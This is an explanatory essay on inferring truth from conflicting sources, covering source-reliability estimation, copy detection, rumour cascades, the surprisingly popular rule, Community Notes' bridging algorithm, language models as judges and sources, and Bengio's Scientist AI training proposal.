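The model can also be used outside medicine. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which presents software for fitting it, mentions applications to astronomical images and to the error rates of bioinformatics algorithms.

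### Why agreement reveals accuracy

It may seem suspicious that the analyst recovered the three accuracies without a single correct answer. A short calculation shows where the information comes from. Write a for a source's accuracy and let q = 2a − 1, so that q is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, and each is equally accurate whether the truth is yes or no, this happens with probability

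a_A × a_B + (1 − a_A) × (1 − a_B)

Let E = 2 × agreement − 1. Substituting gives E_AB = q_A × q_B. Ada and Ben agree on 74% of the questions, Ada and Cal on 66%, and Ben and Cal on 62%, so the three values of E are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. That makes three equations with three unknowns, and multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves only Ada's accuracy:

q_A² = E_AB × E_AC / E_BC = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

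Two sources would not have been enough, because how often Ada and Ben agree determines only the product of their q's. Accuracies of 98% and 75% would produce the same rate of agreement as 90% and 80%.

Even with three sources, two solutions fit the data. If q_A² is 0.64, then q_A is either 0.8 or −0.8, and Ada is right either 90% or 10% of the time. In the second case, Ben is right 20% of the time and Cal 30%, and every answer the analyst accepted is wrong. Both solutions predict the same responses from the sources, so even unlimited data of this kind could not single out one of them. This is called a failure of identifiability. Choosing the first solution requires assuming that sources do better than chance, which the analyst did by starting from the majority vote. Starting EM from the minority answers would have led to accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%.

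The assumption is reasonable for most questions about dates or birthplaces, but it is false for popular misconceptions. In those cases, the method will rate people who hold the misconception as more reliable and those who don't as less reliable.

### False claims and omissions

Facts found on the web add a complication because a question can have several true answers. For example, a book may have three authors, but one shop may list only the first and another may add someone who had nothing to do with the book.

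TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2008, was an early method for conflicting websites. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, set out its formulas. Each source s has a trustworthiness T_s, and the method treats 1 − T_s as the chance that a claim from s is wrong. If several sources give the same value v, the chance that all of them are wrong is the product of these numbers. TruthFinder turns the product into a score, σ, and then into a confidence, C:

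σ(v) = −∑ ln(1 − T_s), C(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γσ(v)))

The trustworthiness of a source is the average confidence of its claims, and the method alternates between calculating trustworthiness and confidence. Another term lets similar values support each other, so a list of two authors raises the confidence of a longer list containing both. The constant γ allows for sources that are not independent. If two sources with a trustworthiness of 0.8 each were independent, they would have a 4% chance of both being wrong, so the confidence of a claim they shared would be 96%. With γ at 0.1, the setting Waguih and Berti-Équille used, the confidence is 58%.

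TruthFinder does not lower its confidence in a value v when a source gives a different value, except through the adjustment for similarity. Its confidence in any value that a source claims is therefore above 0.5. This does no harm when there is one true value and the analyst picks the highest score, but it makes the method useless for deciding which of the people named as a book's authors really wrote it. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) reports that, in tests on book authors and film directors with a cut-off of 0.5, TruthFinder accepted every candidate, true or false.

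Their own method, the latent truth model, also learns from what sources leave out. They explain it with three cast lists for a Harry Potter film. IMDB names Daniel Radcliffe, Emma Watson and Rupert Grint, while Netflix names only Radcliffe. An invented site, BadSource.com, names Radcliffe, Watson and Johnny Depp, who was not in the film. A majority vote correctly rejects Depp but also wrongly rejects Grint, since each has one vote out of three. Lowering the threshold to a third accepts both.

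The model treats every candidate as a separate true-or-false question and gives each source two rates. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the source lists a value if it is true, and *specificity* is the probability that it omits a value if it is false. Netflix's list is short but contains no errors, so it has low sensitivity and high specificity. If a source lists some of the cast but not Grint, the model counts the omission as evidence that he was not in the film. If the source lists nobody from the film, the model does not count the omission.

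Suppose that the sensitivities of IMDB, Netflix and BadSource.com are 0.95, 0.35 and 0.65, and their specificities 0.95, 0.99 and 0.5 (these numbers are invented). With even prior odds, the odds on Grint are

(0.95/0.05) × (0.65/0.99) × (0.35/0.5) = 8.7

which is a probability of 90%. The same calculation for Depp gives 4%. Most of the difference comes from IMDB, whose omissions are informative because its lists are nearly complete.

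In practice nobody supplies the rates. Zhao and colleagues first label every candidate true or false at random. They then go through the candidates repeatedly, drawing a new label for each one based on its sources' records on all the other candidates, and average each candidate's labels over many passes.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their model also has the two-version problem. They give it a strong prior that sources rarely assert falsehoods, since otherwise it "could flip every truth" and still fit the data. On the book data, this prior had the weight of about 1,000 imaginary observations per source. They also tested the model on artificial data to see when it fails. It was almost perfectly accurate until the sources' quality fell below about 0.6, and at a specificity of around 0.3 it was close to guessing.

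On 100 books with hand-labelled authors, the model correctly classified 99.5% of the candidates, against 88% for voting. On 100 films, the figures were 89.2% and 82.1%. Its estimates of the sources' reliability also look sensible. The model estimated a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.90 for IMDB, and 0.50 and 0.99 for Fandango, a ticket seller.

### Overlap, independence and stable reliability

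All these methods compare sources on shared questions, so the sources must overlap. Suppose Ben and Cal had only 100 questions in common. Their 62% agreement would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which makes the standard error of E_BC about 0.10. If E_BC were one standard error too high, Ada's estimated accuracy would drop from 90% to 84%. If it were one standard error too low, q_A² would exceed 1, which is impossible. With 10,000 shared questions, an error of one standard error in either direction would move her estimate only to 89% or 91%.

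Agreement among sources can mislead when they have answered only a few of the same questions. In an example from a survey by Li and colleagues, three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians. Sources 1 and 3 say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and source 2 says Hawaii. The survey presents Hawaii as the answer that truth discovery would find. But sources 2 and 3 agree with the other sources equally often. Source 1 agrees with source 2 against source 3 on George Washington, and with source 3 against source 2 on Obama. Sources 2 and 3 agree against source 1 on three other politicians, and all three sources differ on Gandhi. A method that uses only agreement between sources therefore has no basis for preferring source 2's answer of Hawaii. It would need more questions or some outside knowledge.

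Conditional independence matters just as much. If Cal sometimes copied Ben, so that they agreed 75% of the time while their accuracies stayed the same, the formula would put Ada, the most accurate of the three, at 78%, below Ben at 93% and Cal at 79%.

The methods also assume that a source is equally reliable on every topic. A newspaper might be right about 95% of dates and 65% of motives. If half its claims are of each kind, its estimated accuracy will be around 80%, so when it reports a motive, the odds that the report is true will be multiplied by 4 when they should be multiplied by less than 2. An analyst could estimate the two accuracies separately, but each estimate would then rest on half as many claims. The estimate for motives might have very little evidence behind it, since few sources make independent claims about the same person's reasons.

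### Twelve algorithms compared

By 2014, researchers had published many such methods, usually with a test in which the new method performed best. Waguih and Berti-Équille programmed 12 of them in a common framework and ran them on 9,120 artificial data sets and five real ones. The table gives the precision of three entries on the real data. Precision is the percentage of the values a method accepted that were correct.

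| Data | Sources | Majority vote | TruthFinder | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book authors | 877 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 100 (MLE) |
| Flight times and gates | 38 | 82.1 | 79.7 | 91.1 (Accu) |
| Weather | 16 | 63.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 (TruthFinder) |
| City populations | 4,264 | 82.1 | 85.1 | 85.4 (AccuNoDep) |
| Biographies | 771,132 | 70.7 | 70.6 | 70.9 (2-Estimates) |

No method was consistently best, and even with the best one chosen afterwards for each data set, the average gain over a majority vote was 3.2 points. Part of that gain is misleading, because MLE, an EM method for yes/no claims, scored 100% on books with a specificity of zero. Both results are possible only if the test had no false claims, so a program that accepted every claim would have done as well.

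Accu, which looks for copying between sources, made the only large gain, on flights. AccuNoDep, the version that assumes sources are independent, scored 79.2% there, below the majority vote. But on weather, Accu scored only 52.3%. In the biographies, sources overlapped little. The average source made 14 claims, and the average item had 1.05 different values, so the methods had few conflicts to learn from.

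The latent truth model came last on books, with 85.5%, which is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' result on data from the same website. Waguih and Berti-Équille gave it priors worth about one imaginary observation per source instead of 1,000, and the results varied so much that they averaged 100 runs. Much of the original result may have come from the strong assumption that sources are mostly truthful.

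The artificial data tested that assumption. When 80% of the sources were always wrong and there were few candidate values, most methods had a precision between 10% and 40%. Precision rose with the number of candidates, probably because the wrong sources then disagreed with one another. Every method failed when sources ranged gradually from always wrong to always right, with the number of true claims per source following an exponential curve. Waguih and Berti-Équille thought the real web might look like this.

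They also point out that the 12 methods accept only direct, positive claims. None can represent "according to one source, another source claims this", so the methods could use a sentence such as the harbourmaster's story about his father and the flood only if its chain of speakers were removed.

### Language models as judges and as sources

In *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini conflicting claims about books, films and flights and asked it which were true. They compared it with majority voting, the latent truth model and two other methods, and scored each by F1, which combines precision with the share of true values found.

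| Data | Best older method | GPT-4o-mini, best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Films | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Flights | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The language model came first on all three, but its task was different because each prompt covers a single book, film or flight. The model therefore cannot learn that a shop is careless from its mistakes about other books. It has to rely on agreement within the prompt and on whatever it learned in training. Kucuk and colleagues checked for memorized timetables by replacing flight numbers with meaningless codes. The best score fell only from 0.912 to 0.905, so memorized timetables are an unlikely explanation. But the prompts still named the sources, so the model could have used general knowledge about which ones to trust, such as that airlines are usually right about their own departure times.

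The results also depended on the prompt and the model. When the prompts for books said "entity" and "source" instead of "book" and "seller", the best score was 0.53, well below the latent truth model. On flights, GPT-4o scored 0.81 with the prompt that had worked well for its smaller version, slightly below the best older method, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.34. Kucuk and colleagues reported the best of 16 prompts on each data set but ran the older methods with default settings, so the small lead on films is weak evidence of an advantage over them.

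Asking a model to judge each source explicitly has not yet helped much either. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures how language models handle documents that contradict each other, and gives every document equal weight. In a small trial, a model first rated how trustworthy the retrieved documents were and then rewrote its answers to TruthfulQA. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, a difference of one or two questions on a test of that size.

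Language models can also be the sources. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) tested 13 agents, each a language model with a particular prompt or procedure. The 13 agents shared five underlying models. On 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, a majority vote was right 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% for a version of Dawid and Skene's model with one accuracy per agent.

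Six of the agents used the same weak model, Llama 3.2. Because they often agreed, the procedure rated them the most reliable and gave them even more weight in the next round. Its final answers matched the most common answer among those six on 98.8% of the questions, and that answer was right 47% of the time. On simulated agents that erred independently, the same program reached 99.2% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for voting, which suggests that the shared model caused the problem. Counting agents with the same underlying model as roughly one vote raised the MMLU score to 71.6%, though this correction lowers accuracy when the largest group is also the most accurate.

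A few correct answers helped more than any of these refinements when they were used to choose an agent. With 20 labelled questions, Berti-Equille could pick out one good agent, which on its own was right on 80.5% of MMLU questions. Fixing the correct answers for up to a fifth of the questions and continuing the joint estimation changed accuracy on the other MMLU questions by at most 0.1 percentage points, because each known answer added just one observation to an agent's record.

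## Copied reports, rumours and errors that many people share

The formula that recovered Ada's, Ben's and Cal's accuracies goes badly wrong if one of them copies. Suppose Cal stops working out his own answers and repeats whatever Ben says. Ada now agrees with each of them on 74% of the questions, and they agree with each other on all of them. The three values of E become 0.48, 0.48 and 1, so

q_Ada² = (0.48 × 0.48) / 1 = 0.23 and q_Ben² = (0.48 × 1) / 0.48 = 1

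Ada's estimated accuracy falls from 90% to 74%, and Ben's rises from 80% to 100%. The analyst will believe Ben every time, including on the one question in five that he gets wrong, and would do better to listen to Ada alone. Asking more questions won't help, since the rates of agreement would stay the same. Even if the analyst finds out about the copying and drops Cal, the two remaining sources are too few for the formula.

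### Shared mistakes

Ben and Cal's perfect agreement might also mean that both are always right. The two explanations are hard to separate on yes/no questions, where two people who are wrong must give the same answer. But on questions where independent mistakes rarely match, such as birthdays, a shared mistake suggests copying. Teachers reason this way about exam papers, and editors of ancient texts about manuscripts. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this reasoning into a calculation, which is the basis of the Accu method that did so well on flight times.

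The calculation compares two explanations of what a pair of sources say. Either both answer independently, or one copies some of its answers from the other. Suppose that an independent answer is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its answers and works out the rest. Each question that both sources answer then has one of three outcomes:

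| Outcome | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.160 | 400 |
| Different answers | 0.3596 | 0.0719 | 0.2 |

If α is the prior probability of copying, and the sources share t true answers and f false ones and differ on d questions, the odds of copying are

[α / (1 − α)] × 1.2^t × 400^f × 0.2^d

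For example, two bookshops might list ten of the same books, naming the same authors for eight and different authors for two. If the prior probability of copying, α, is 20%, it falls to 4% when all eight shared answers are right but rises to 93% when one of them is wrong, even though the shops still agree on eight books.

Shared correct answers are weak evidence of copying. Ten of them, with no disagreements, would raise the probability of copying from 20% to 61%. A shared mistake is stronger evidence when the sources could have made many other mistakes. On a yes/no question, where only one wrong answer is possible, the ratio would be about 4 instead of 400. The ratio also shrinks if one wrong answer is especially tempting, such as a person's previous employer, because two independent sources may well both give it.

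Counting shared mistakes requires knowing which answers are wrong, which in turn requires discounting the copies. The program by Dong and colleagues therefore alternates between detecting copies and choosing answers. In their example, five websites list the employers of five researchers. Site 1 is right about all five. Sites 4 and 5 copy from site 3 with a few changes, so the majority is wrong about three of the researchers. The program starts without any true answers. It puts the probability of copying at 87% for sites 1 and 2, which agree about three people, and at 99% for each pair among sites 3, 4 and 5. It then discounts these sites' votes and picks provisional answers. All the answers that sites 1 and 2 share now appear to be true, so their probability of copying drops to 18%. Sites 3, 4 and 5 still share mistakes, so their probabilities stay at 97% or more.

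This version gets four of the five employers right. A version that also estimates each site's accuracy gets all five right. Its final accuracy estimates range from 97% for site 1 to 21% for site 5, close to the true values of 100% and 20%. TruthFinder, which discounts all agreement by the same constant, accepts everything on site 3 as true.

The program has to allow for copying from the first round. Otherwise a much-copied mistake can win the first vote and count as true, and the sites that share it no longer have a mistake in common. Li and colleagues mention a Google search for the height of Mount Everest in which the most frequent answer was 29,035 feet, although they took Wikipedia's 29,029 as the truth. A program that accepted 29,035 would find nothing odd in so many pages repeating it. (Nepal and China announced a new figure, about 29,032 feet, in 2020.)

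A copier may still find some answers independently, so the method reduces its vote instead of ignoring it. If three shops agree and each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, the first shop counts as one vote, the second as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 and the third as 0.68² = 0.46. Together they count as 2.14 votes.

Dong and colleagues tested this on listings from AbeBooks, a marketplace where 877 shops offered 1,263 computer-science books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books and counted an author list as wrong if a name was missing or out of order. A majority vote got 71 of the books right. Only estimating the shops' accuracy raised this to 79, only allowing for copying raised it to 83, and doing both raised it to 87. The shops that were probably copied by the most others were not especially accurate. One of them, Caiman, listed 1,024 books with an estimated accuracy of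 55%, and a vote among the ten most copied shops was right only 58% of the time.

The method is weak against liars who appear to be independent. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, Dong and colleagues added sources that all gave the same false answer to one question. Even a thousand of them could not get that answer accepted if they also copied each other on everything else, but six could if they gave unrelated answers to about half of the other questions.

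### How a rumour gathers support

False reports also spread among people who don't mean to deceive anyone. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time (the first bankruptcy was real). A careless website may repeat such a story, but careful people can also have a good reason to repeat it.

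Economists call this an *information cascade*. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, everyone who hears it has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and people post their opinions one after another, having read all the earlier posts. If the first two people post that the claim is true, the odds that it is true become (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4 to 1. Even if the third person's clue suggests the claim is false, the odds only fall to 2.3 to 1, so it is sensible to agree with the others. Because the third person would have posted the same opinion whatever their clue, the fourth person learns nothing from that post and agrees too, as does everyone after them.

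A reader who finds a thousand of these posts should still put the odds at 5.4 to 1, because only the first two contain any information about the answer. Each participant has reasoned correctly, but the later posts don't reveal their writers' own evidence. The first two clues are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so nearly one in six of the cascades that start with two matching clues settles on the wrong answer.

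Real people are less consistent than this, though they do influence each other. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, summarise studies in which later contributors followed the trend of early public feedback, which made their errors correlated. According to *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), even weak social influence can undermine the wisdom of a crowd. But the same paper found that combining as few as four answers that groups had agreed on after discussion gave better results than combining those of thousands of individuals. One likely reason is that people in a discussion exchange arguments as well as opinions, and a good argument includes evidence that a bare repost leaves out.

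Arkaitz Zubiaga and other researchers compiled PHEME, a collection of rumours that developed on Twitter during news events such as the 2014 Sydney siege. Journalists identified the rumours and marked each one true, false or unverified. Other annotators marked how people replied, for instance whether they supported or denied the rumour. Rumour detectors trained on such data predict the journalists' label from the wording of the posts, the replies and the pattern of sharing.

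These detectors still depend on known answers, since somebody had to check the rumours first. The label "unverified" means only that the journalists didn't know whether a rumour was true. Because the collection covers only a handful of events, a detector could score well by learning that most rumours about one of them were false. A fair test has to use events that were not in the detector's training data.

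False news spreads more widely online than true news, according to a 2018 study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral cited in *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026). Wide sharing can therefore count against a story, even though one might expect somebody to have objected if it were false. If 2% of false stories and 1% of true ones reached 100,000 people (invented figures), reaching that many would halve the odds that a story was true. This would still be weak evidence, and a single document with a likelihood ratio of 20 in the story's favour would easily outweigh it.

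### Speakers with something to gain

People say false things out of ignorance or by copying others, but also because it benefits them. Readers usually have to guess at this motive, so it is another latent variable that, along with the truth, affects what a person says.

Imagine an inquiry into whether a factory's boiler was safe. A neutral engineer gives the right answer 90% of the time. The factory's owner says "safe" 99% of the time if the boiler was safe and 80% of the time if it wasn't. A third, anonymous witness is equally likely to have the engineer's habits or the owner's. The likelihood ratios in favour of what each witness says are as follows.

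| Witness | Says "safe" | Says "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral engineer | 9 | 9 |
| Owner | 1.2 | 20 |
| Anonymous | 2.1 | 10 |

The owner's assurance that the boiler is safe is almost useless as evidence, but the owner's admission that it is unsafe is stronger evidence than the same statement from the engineer. The owner would rarely call a safe boiler unsafe, while the engineer does so one time in ten. American federal courts apply similar reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, but they can admit a statement by someone who is unavailable to testify if it was so contrary to that person's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

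What the anonymous witness says is also evidence about the witness. If the boiler was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, hearing "safe" raises the probability that this witness thinks like the owner from 50% to 64%. We could learn more from a longer record, because someone whose mistakes nearly all favour one company probably has some connection with it.

Dawid and Skene's model can represent the owner's bias, because it gives each source an error rate for each true answer. But it assumes that these rates stay the same from case to case. The owner may be reliable about a competitor's boiler, or biased in the other direction, so a model would have to estimate what the speaker stood to gain from each claim. It would also have to allow for shared motives. If ten of the owner's managers say that the boiler was safe, their errors are not independent, even if none of them copied another.

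Estimates of motive can also be wrong. A suspect may confess to protect a son, and a company may admit a small fault to draw attention away from a larger one. Both admissions seem to go against the speaker's interests only because the listener has misjudged those interests.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

When most people make the same mistake, counting votes can't recover the truth, but asking the voters a second question may help. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people for their own answer and a prediction of how others would answer. Their rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

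Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say "yes", perhaps because they know it is a large, historic city. The minority who say "no" probably know the capital is Harrisburg. They also expect to be outvoted, while those who say "yes" expect almost everyone to agree with them. Fewer people therefore say "yes" than the crowd predicts, so the rule correctly selects "no".

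Prelec and colleagues work this out for ideal respondents. What everybody knows puts the odds at 7 to 5 in favour of Philadelphia. Each respondent also has a private clue, which points to yes with probability 20/21 if Philadelphia is the capital and 2/3 if it isn't. For someone whose clue points to yes, the odds become

(7/5) × (20/21) / (2/3) = 2

and that person votes yes with 67% confidence. For someone whose clue points to no, they become (7/5) × (1/21) / (1/3) = 1/5, which gives a vote of no with 83% confidence.

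Each respondent predicts the vote by weighing the two possibilities, that Philadelphia is the capital and that it isn't. A yes voter expects yes to get (2/3) × (20/21) + (1/3) × (2/3) = 86% of the votes. A no voter, who thinks Philadelphia is probably not the capital, expects 71%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 67% of people vote yes. That is below the average prediction of 81%, so the rule selects no.

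Columbia really is the capital of South Carolina. For this question, Prelec and colleagues give the respondents different background knowledge, with odds of 2 to 1 against Columbia and a clue that points to yes with probability 2/3 if it is the capital and 1/6 if it isn't. The votes and confidence levels are still exactly the same.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for yes | 67% | 67% |
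| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted vote for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

No method that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right, because those data are the same for both. The predictions differ because they also reflect knowledge the respondents share, which a vote counts again with every voter.

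Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most predicted votes were close to an even split, so the rule had little chance to overturn the majority. On the 290 questions where people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

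Art prices show where the surprisingly popular rule helps most. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority recognised this only 10% of the time. Most works are cheap, and each professional allowed for that separately. In effect, the rule needed only about 25% of the votes to choose the higher price, instead of the 50% that a majority vote needs.

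Someone who wants a particular answer to win could predict a dishonestly low vote for it. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest a payment scheme called the *Bayesian truth serum*. It rewards people for accurate predictions and also scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual vote share to its predicted share. In the Philadelphia example, "no" scores about ln(33/19) = 0.55, and "yes" scores about ln(67/81) = −0.19. In theory, people earn the most by answering honestly, and nobody needs to know the correct answer to pay them.

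The rule could therefore apply to questions that nobody can check, including historical disputes, but it can't do better than the evidence its respondents have. It also needs respondents to predict how many others will agree with them. People who wrote old letters and web pages seldom recorded such predictions, and most can no longer provide them, so an analyst working with existing text would need a substitute.

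Using language models as the crowd has not worked so far. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, collected 125 answers per question from five open models, along with confidence ratings and predictions of how the votes would split. None of five ways to combine the answers, including the surprisingly popular rule, consistently beat a single answer from one model. On difficult expert-level questions, the surprisingly *unpopular* answer was right 80% of the time. The models were better at predicting each other's answers than at identifying the truth. The rule works only when a minority knows the right answer and expects the majority to miss it, which was rarely the case among the models.

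Models also make many of the same mistakes, as Berti-Equille's 13 agents did. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but choosing the right model for each question would have required knowing the answers.

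*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Averaging three equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters would. With a correlation of 0.2, it would reduce the error as much as averaging 2.1 independent forecasters.

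Shared knowledge and shared misconceptions explain only part of the agreement between models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models still agreed well above chance. It is more likely that their makers used similar data and training methods than that one model copied from another. A copy detector might still flag copying, which would be useful because it would lower the weight given to the models' agreement.

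### Agreement between opponents

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses another alternative to counting votes. Users write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context. Others rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Until 28 February 2022, a simple majority decided which notes appeared under posts, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). X then switched to a *bridging* algorithm, which selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful.

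Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe its core. The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where μ is the overall mean, i_u is higher for users who rate generously, and i_n is higher for notes that people like whatever their viewpoint. The last term multiplies the user's position on a scale of viewpoints by the note's position on the same scale. It is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides. Nobody tells the algorithm which side anyone is on. It fits all these numbers at once by making the squared errors of its predictions small, with a penalty for large values, and X generally publishes a note if i_n is above 0.40.

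In a simplified example, let μ be 0.5 and every i_u be 0, and place the users in two camps at f_u = 1 and f_u = −1. Note P gets 950 ratings of "helpful" from the first camp and 50 of "not helpful" from the second. Note Q also gets 1,000 ratings, and 95% of each camp find it helpful. Both notes have 95% support, but for P the model has to satisfy

0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0

so i_n is 0 and f_n is 0.5. For Q, the average rating is 0.95 in both camps, so i_n is 0.45 and f_n is 0. X would publish Q but not P.

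The penalties matter if the second camp never rates P, because the data then determine only the sum i_n + f_n, which must be about 0.5. In X's open-source code, the penalty is five times heavier for i_n than for f_n, so the solution with the smallest penalty is i_n = 0.08 and f_n = 0.42, and X still would not publish the note. In data up to January 2025, Selvam and colleagues counted 1.85 million notes. Only 7.9% of them had the status that makes them visible, although 59.7% of all ratings were "helpful".

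X publishes its code and data, so outsiders can test the system. *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7% of its decisions. The value i_n measures how helpful people with different views find a note, not whether the note is true. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation in different languages, cites emerging research suggesting that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least in some domains. It adds that bridging does not address bias by omission.

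The single scale of viewpoints is another limitation. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each user and note two positions instead of one. The first scale corresponded to left and right in politics, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Adding the second scale improved predictions of held-back ratings, while a third added little. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided users politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided users least on the second scale and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should have published them. But the result shows that people on opposite political sides can share an outlook that affects their ratings, and when they do, the algorithm gives their agreement too much weight.

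X's rules may also have made raters less independent. Since September 2022, users have gained standing when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lost it when they don't, and new users need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared the months before and after this change. The smaller viewpoint group's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 users active in both periods, the correlation between the viewpoint term and their ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. These users may have become fairer, but Alimohammadi and colleagues think that many began to rate as they expected the majority to. If so, their ratings became the kind of rumour cascade that the system should help to correct.

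Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, found that small coordinated groups could have pushed some lower-quality notes over the threshold. X has since added countermeasures. But the system can also fail without bad actors. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports tests on more than 15,000 simulated datasets, in which the researchers knew which notes were helpful. When they simulated rater and note biases that they considered realistic, the algorithm failed to publish many of the helpful notes.

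Bridging does not protect against a mistake that both camps make. If 95% of each camp believe the same myth about a medicine and like a note that repeats it, that note gets the same i_n of 0.45 as note Q. The surprisingly popular rule might still find the right answer if a few doctors knew it and expected to be outvoted, but without such a minority it fails too. A poll in Ptolemy's Alexandria would probably have found that nearly everyone thought the Sun went round the Earth and expected everyone else to say so. Evidence against this came in 1610, when Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which Ptolemy's system could not explain.

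## Training a language model to explain claims instead of repeating them

No method of counting the Alexandrians' answers would have exposed their mistake, but we can explain why they made it. The Earth turns, nobody feels it turning, and the Sun appears to cross the sky. This explanation accounts for what people in Alexandria said and fits what Galileo saw. Bengio and colleagues propose training a network to find explanations like this one, and to include in each explanation a probability that the claim itself is true. Their wider aim is to prove a theorem about the safety of such a network, but their training method might also be a way to learn from testimony.

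### From a recorded claim to a training signal

The Scientist AI has two main parts. The *Predictor* is a neural network that takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x and the training data. The *Explainer* is a trained model that proposes statements that might help explain y, and may arrange them in a chain or graph of causes. (Fornasiere and colleagues call these parts the estimator and the generator.) The Explainer only proposes statements, and the Predictor can give a persuasive but false one a low probability, so it should do little harm.

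Take the anonymous witness at the boiler inquiry, who may be neutral or may have a stake in the factory. The dataset contains the record that this witness stated, "The boiler was safe." To explain the record, the Explainer might propose that the witness has a stake in the factory. Under Requirement 4.6 of the paper, it must also include the claim itself, restated as a fact about the world: the boiler was safe. The Predictor then estimates how probable each proposed statement is, and how probable the witness's words are if it is true or false. With the figures from the inquiry, and a safe and an unsafe boiler equally likely, there are four combinations:

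| Boiler safe? | Witness has a stake? | Probability beforehand | Probability of saying "safe" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.2475 |
| Yes | No | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.2250 |
| No | Yes | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.2000 |
| No | No | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.0250 |

The products add up to 0.6975, which is the probability of the witness's words. The two rows with a safe boiler contribute 0.4725 of this, so the probability that the boiler was safe is 0.4725 / 0.6975, or 68%.

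In a real system, the Predictor would supply every number in the table. Its first guesses would be poor, and training would adjust them to account better for the records. An ordinary language model trained on the same testimony only has to adjust its probabilities for the next word, while the Predictor has to adjust its probabilities that boilers are safe and that witnesses are biased, even if the dataset contains no boiler inspections.

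Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a network would rarely see sentences in factual form outside mathematics and science, and so might not learn to use them for other subjects. Requirement 4.6 addresses this by using every recorded claim to give the network practice in judging whether such a sentence is true. As Bengio told 80,000 Hours, the network has to assign a probability to the underlying claim, but doesn't have to accept it as true. Users can later ask a question in either form. Bengio explained in his 2025 talk that asking what somebody would say gets roughly the answer an ordinary language model would give, while users can ask about the world by using the factual form.

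The Explainer draws a few small sets of statements, and the Predictor averages over them, because there are too many possible explanations to go through them all. Thirty yes/no statements already have more than a billion combinations. The system can also draw and average over explanations this way after training, for hard questions. Bengio and colleagues compare this to sketching a proof, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a direct guess.

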